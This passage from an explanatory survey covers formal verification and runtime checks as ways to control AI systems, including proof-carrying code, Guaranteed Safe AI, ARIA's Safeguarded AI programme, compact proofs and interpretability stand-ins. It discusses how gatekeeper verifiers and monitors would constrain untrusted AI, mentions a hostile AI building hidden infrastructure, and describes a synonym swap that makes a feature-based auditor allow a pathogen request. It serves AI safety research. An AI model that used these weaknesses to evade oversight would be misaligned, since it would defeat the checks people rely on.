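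Proofs can also reduce the overhead of runtime checks. Schneider describes prototypes that insert a monitor's checks into a program's code, then remove those that an analysis of the program shows to be unnecessary. If the analysis could remove every check, the program would need no monitor.

The table lists the main options for several requirements. The last column gives an assumption that must still hold even if the proof or check is correct.

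| Requirement | Offline route | Runtime route | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planned route avoids the walls | Certify boxes of latent inputs and sample only from them | Check each route and redraw if it fails | The map is right and the robot follows the route |
| A text follows a grammar | Prove the grammar checker correct | Mask tokens that the grammar forbids | The model finishes the text |
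| Harmful responses to a prompt are rare | Add up the probabilities of individual responses | Block each response that the oracle rejects | The oracle recognises harm |
| Similar inputs get similar outputs | Verify two copies of the network together | Compare each decision with stored ones and raise an alarm | The distance measure reflects real similarity |
| Two groups get similar shares | Bound the rates for the model and its filter together | Override decisions to balance the running totals | The group labels are right and the chosen measure captures fairness |
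| Secrets do not affect public outputs | Verify copies that hold different secrets | Enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading a secret file | The analysis or monitor covers every channel |
| A robot arm never hits a person hard | Prove that a braking motion is safe | Brake whenever the next motion fails its check | Sensors, brakes and people stay within the assumed limits |

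## Can these guarantees be extended to the most capable AI systems?

Verifiers can analyse some image classifiers with over a hundred million parameters, or short responses from a language model, but none can analyse everything a leading AI model might do. Even so, some researchers argue that proof should be the basis for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Under most of their proposals, the AI would have to supply a proof with each program, design or plan, and people could use the output only if a simple, trusted checker accepted the proof. This wouldn't require analysing the network.

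### Proofs from untrusted systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people could use the work of an AI they neither understand nor trust, as long as it came with a valid proof. This is because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and a proof that was very hard to find can be easy to check.

Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only software of this kind. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it with drones. The design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before acting, so the attack could fail at any stage.

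Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs in use will generally not be neural networks, because networks look too messy to verify. A network would discover useful knowledge or algorithms, and AI would then turn these into ordinary code with a proof. The guarantee would cover only that code, so the plan depends on how much of a network's ability can be rewritten as code.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

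*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For a self-driving car, the world model might cover other road users and the weather, and the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules.

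Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every context |
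| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proved bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9 is a proved bound on the probability of failure, which BEAVER already provides for short responses from language models. But BEAVER has no world model, and its toxicity specification is a learned classifier. A high level for one part is therefore little evidence that the whole system is safe.

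The AI can remain uninterpretable in this scheme, because the verifier has to approve any output before it affects the world. Dalrymple and colleagues count both advance proofs and runtime checks as guaranteed safe AI. Much of their proposal is thus a runtime guarantee with a very ambitious oracle that evaluates a plan by its predicted consequences. They also want a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system for when switching the AI off would be dangerous.

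Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee in a way that is easy to calculate. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably works in the model will work in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

over $n$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-step plan has a guarantee of only 37%. Raising that to 99.9% requires an error rate of about one in a million.

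People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving that a plan is safe for all of them. A larger set makes the proof more trustworthy but rules out more plans. For example, a car could hardly move if its plan had to be safe for anything pedestrians might do.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested parts of this agenda through a £59 million programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

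The programme has since cancelled the part that would have developed specialised machine-learning systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification, and now aims to make society more resilient.

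According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes. Nora Ammann is now the director, Dalrymple is a technical adviser, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

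Neither reason for the change implies that gatekeepers are technically impossible. But the programme has moved from controlling what AI does to securing the systems that AI might attack, where formal methods have a better record. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

### Modelling the physical world

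One objection is that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and nobody has complete rules for the physical world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about physics, chemistry and biology. In the comments, Omohundro replies that known physics completely describes ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits.

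Another participant answers that engineers do not derive those models from fundamental physics. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and fill the gaps with measurements. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict in detail how it freezes.

Even if Omohundro is right about physical laws, a proof also needs facts about the situation and a feasible calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept both points, noting that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply, and that verifying a world model against physical laws would take immense computation.

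They also defend world models in general, arguing that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but writing it down does not make it accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

Their other argument is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome. For example, someone can break into a server by knowing one flaw, but proving that nobody can break in requires accounting for all its flaws.

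### Specifying harm to everything else

A participant in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes proving that a program behaves as intended from proving that it harms nothing else. A program can come with a proof that it never writes outside its memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The checker would need a description of every system the program might reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered.

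Biology makes the problem harder still. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This kind of guarantee is far more realistic, because a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. The check would not stop the machine from making a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

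Omohundro describes a similarly limited aim of software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and firm limits on the computing power available to AI. Another participant objects that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and says the risk would be highest before all AI systems run on proven infrastructure.

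### Matching the proof to the deployed system

A correct proof also has to describe the system that people use. One of the open problems Ammann lists for the programme is how to give a regulator who did not carry out the verification good reason to believe that the proof concerns that system. For physical machines, that could mean inspecting the hardware as well as checking the proof.

Software has a simpler version of the problem, because developers often verify only part of a product. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries. CE Labs, which makes the libraries, disputed that the faulty code had been verified, responding that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Users of a library depend on all of it, so they need to know which parts a proof covers.

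### What cheap proofs can solve

For decades, the main practical objection to formal verification was that it took too much expert work. Omohundro wrote in the LessWrong discussion that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The prediction about AI's ability has held up well, as Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show.

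Proofs that take little human effort suit the plan to use untrusted AI. Keles points out that people can leave an AI to search for a proof for days or weeks. Dalrymple says in his interview with ARIA that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat during training than ordinary tests are, because a proof has to cover every case.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes two ways software fails. The program may not do what its specification requires, or the specification may not fit the world. Proofs that are easy to produce largely solve the first problem but not the second, so part of the programme Ammann directs funds better ways for people to write and audit specifications.

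AI can help with that work too, but *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns against assuming that formal work is free of "slop". Ammann also acknowledges that the benefit of using AI for formal methods depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

Making proofs easier to produce does not help when the statement to be proved is false. If a language model sometimes gives dangerous advice, no search will find a valid proof that it never does.

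Some true statements may have no short proof. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a specification is NP-complete. If every network without such an input had a short proof that none exists, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. A more capable AI can find a short proof sooner, but only if one exists. Omohundro's answer is to design systems so that their safety can be verified, which works for new software but not for a large network that already exists.

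Other theoretical limits depend on how strict the goal is. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can meet all three definitions. The result does not apply to a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", because such a verifier does not have to match human ability in every case. It can still serve as a gatekeeper if people can manage without the plans it rejects.

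### Compact proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention the option of understanding a network well enough to prove facts about it directly. They suspect this is often harder than modelling the world, just as a program that plays chess well is more complex than the rules of chess. Researchers have tried this approach on small networks, using mechanistic interpretability to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement.

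In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy across all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

The transformers all used much the same method. They attended more to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s together get about 47%, which leaves little room for error.

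Running a transformer on every sequence proves its exact accuracy, but takes a lot of computation. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the transformer is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers and assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The table gives averages over the 151 transformers.

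| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with simplified attention scores and a simplified direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Check pairs, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

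The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing computation further lowers accuracy much more.

The averaging trick shows how understanding improves a bound. Suppose a correct answer requires $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ to be positive, and the functions take these values:

| $y$ | $f$ | $g$, depending on $z$ | Smallest sum |
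|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 or 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 or 1 | 9 |

Adding the lowest value of each function gives $0+(-1)=-1$, which proves nothing. That sum combines $f$ at $y=1$ with $g$ at $y=2$, but $y$ can't have both values at once. Someone who knows that $g$ depends mostly on $y$ can add the average of $g$ for each $y$ to $f$, which gives 10 in both rows. The rest of $g$ is never below −1, so the total is at least 9.

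Gross, Agrawal and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this effect to choose between competing explanations of another kind of small network. The preferred explanation produced shorter proofs of tighter bounds. Filan's interview with Gross, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), presents the method as a benchmark for interpretability, which is a more modest use than certifying the safety of a large model.

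### Noise without structure

The main obstacle is the part of a network that no explanation covers. Suppose 100 components each add an error of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1 in size. Without a reason why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified the separate matrices that together determine attention. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the full matrices, but a short proof is meant to save that computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up, and suggest that researchers may have to accept heuristic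 estimates instead of worst-case proofs.

Writing each proof by hand was another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's activity in many layers using one shared list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ bounds the error of that description at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

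where $K_l$ limits how much the layer can magnify an earlier error and $\tau_l$ is the error that the layer adds. With $K_l=2$ and $\tau_l=0.01$ throughout, a bound that starts at zero reaches about 41 after 12 layers.

The researchers tested the idea on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within one type of layer but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron together. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%.

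### Verifying the explanation

Explanations of larger language models usually rely on a simpler stand-in network with features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how stable those explanations are when a request is reworded. In one example, replacing one word with a synonym in a request about cultivating a pathogen changed the most active features to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

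They then used a verifier to bound the difference between each stand-in and the part of the model it describes, over a set of inputs that includes reworded sentences. For GPT-2, the bounds grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences in those layers, so loose bounds do not explain the growth.

Training a stand-in with verification in mind cut the proved gap by about 90% in one middle layer of GPT-2. But the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest after rewording. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly due to the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

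The verifier cannot yet propagate a set of prompts through the whole model. Each layer was instead verified on a separate input set built from activations observed at that layer, so the proofs for individual layers do not combine into a proof about the model's output.
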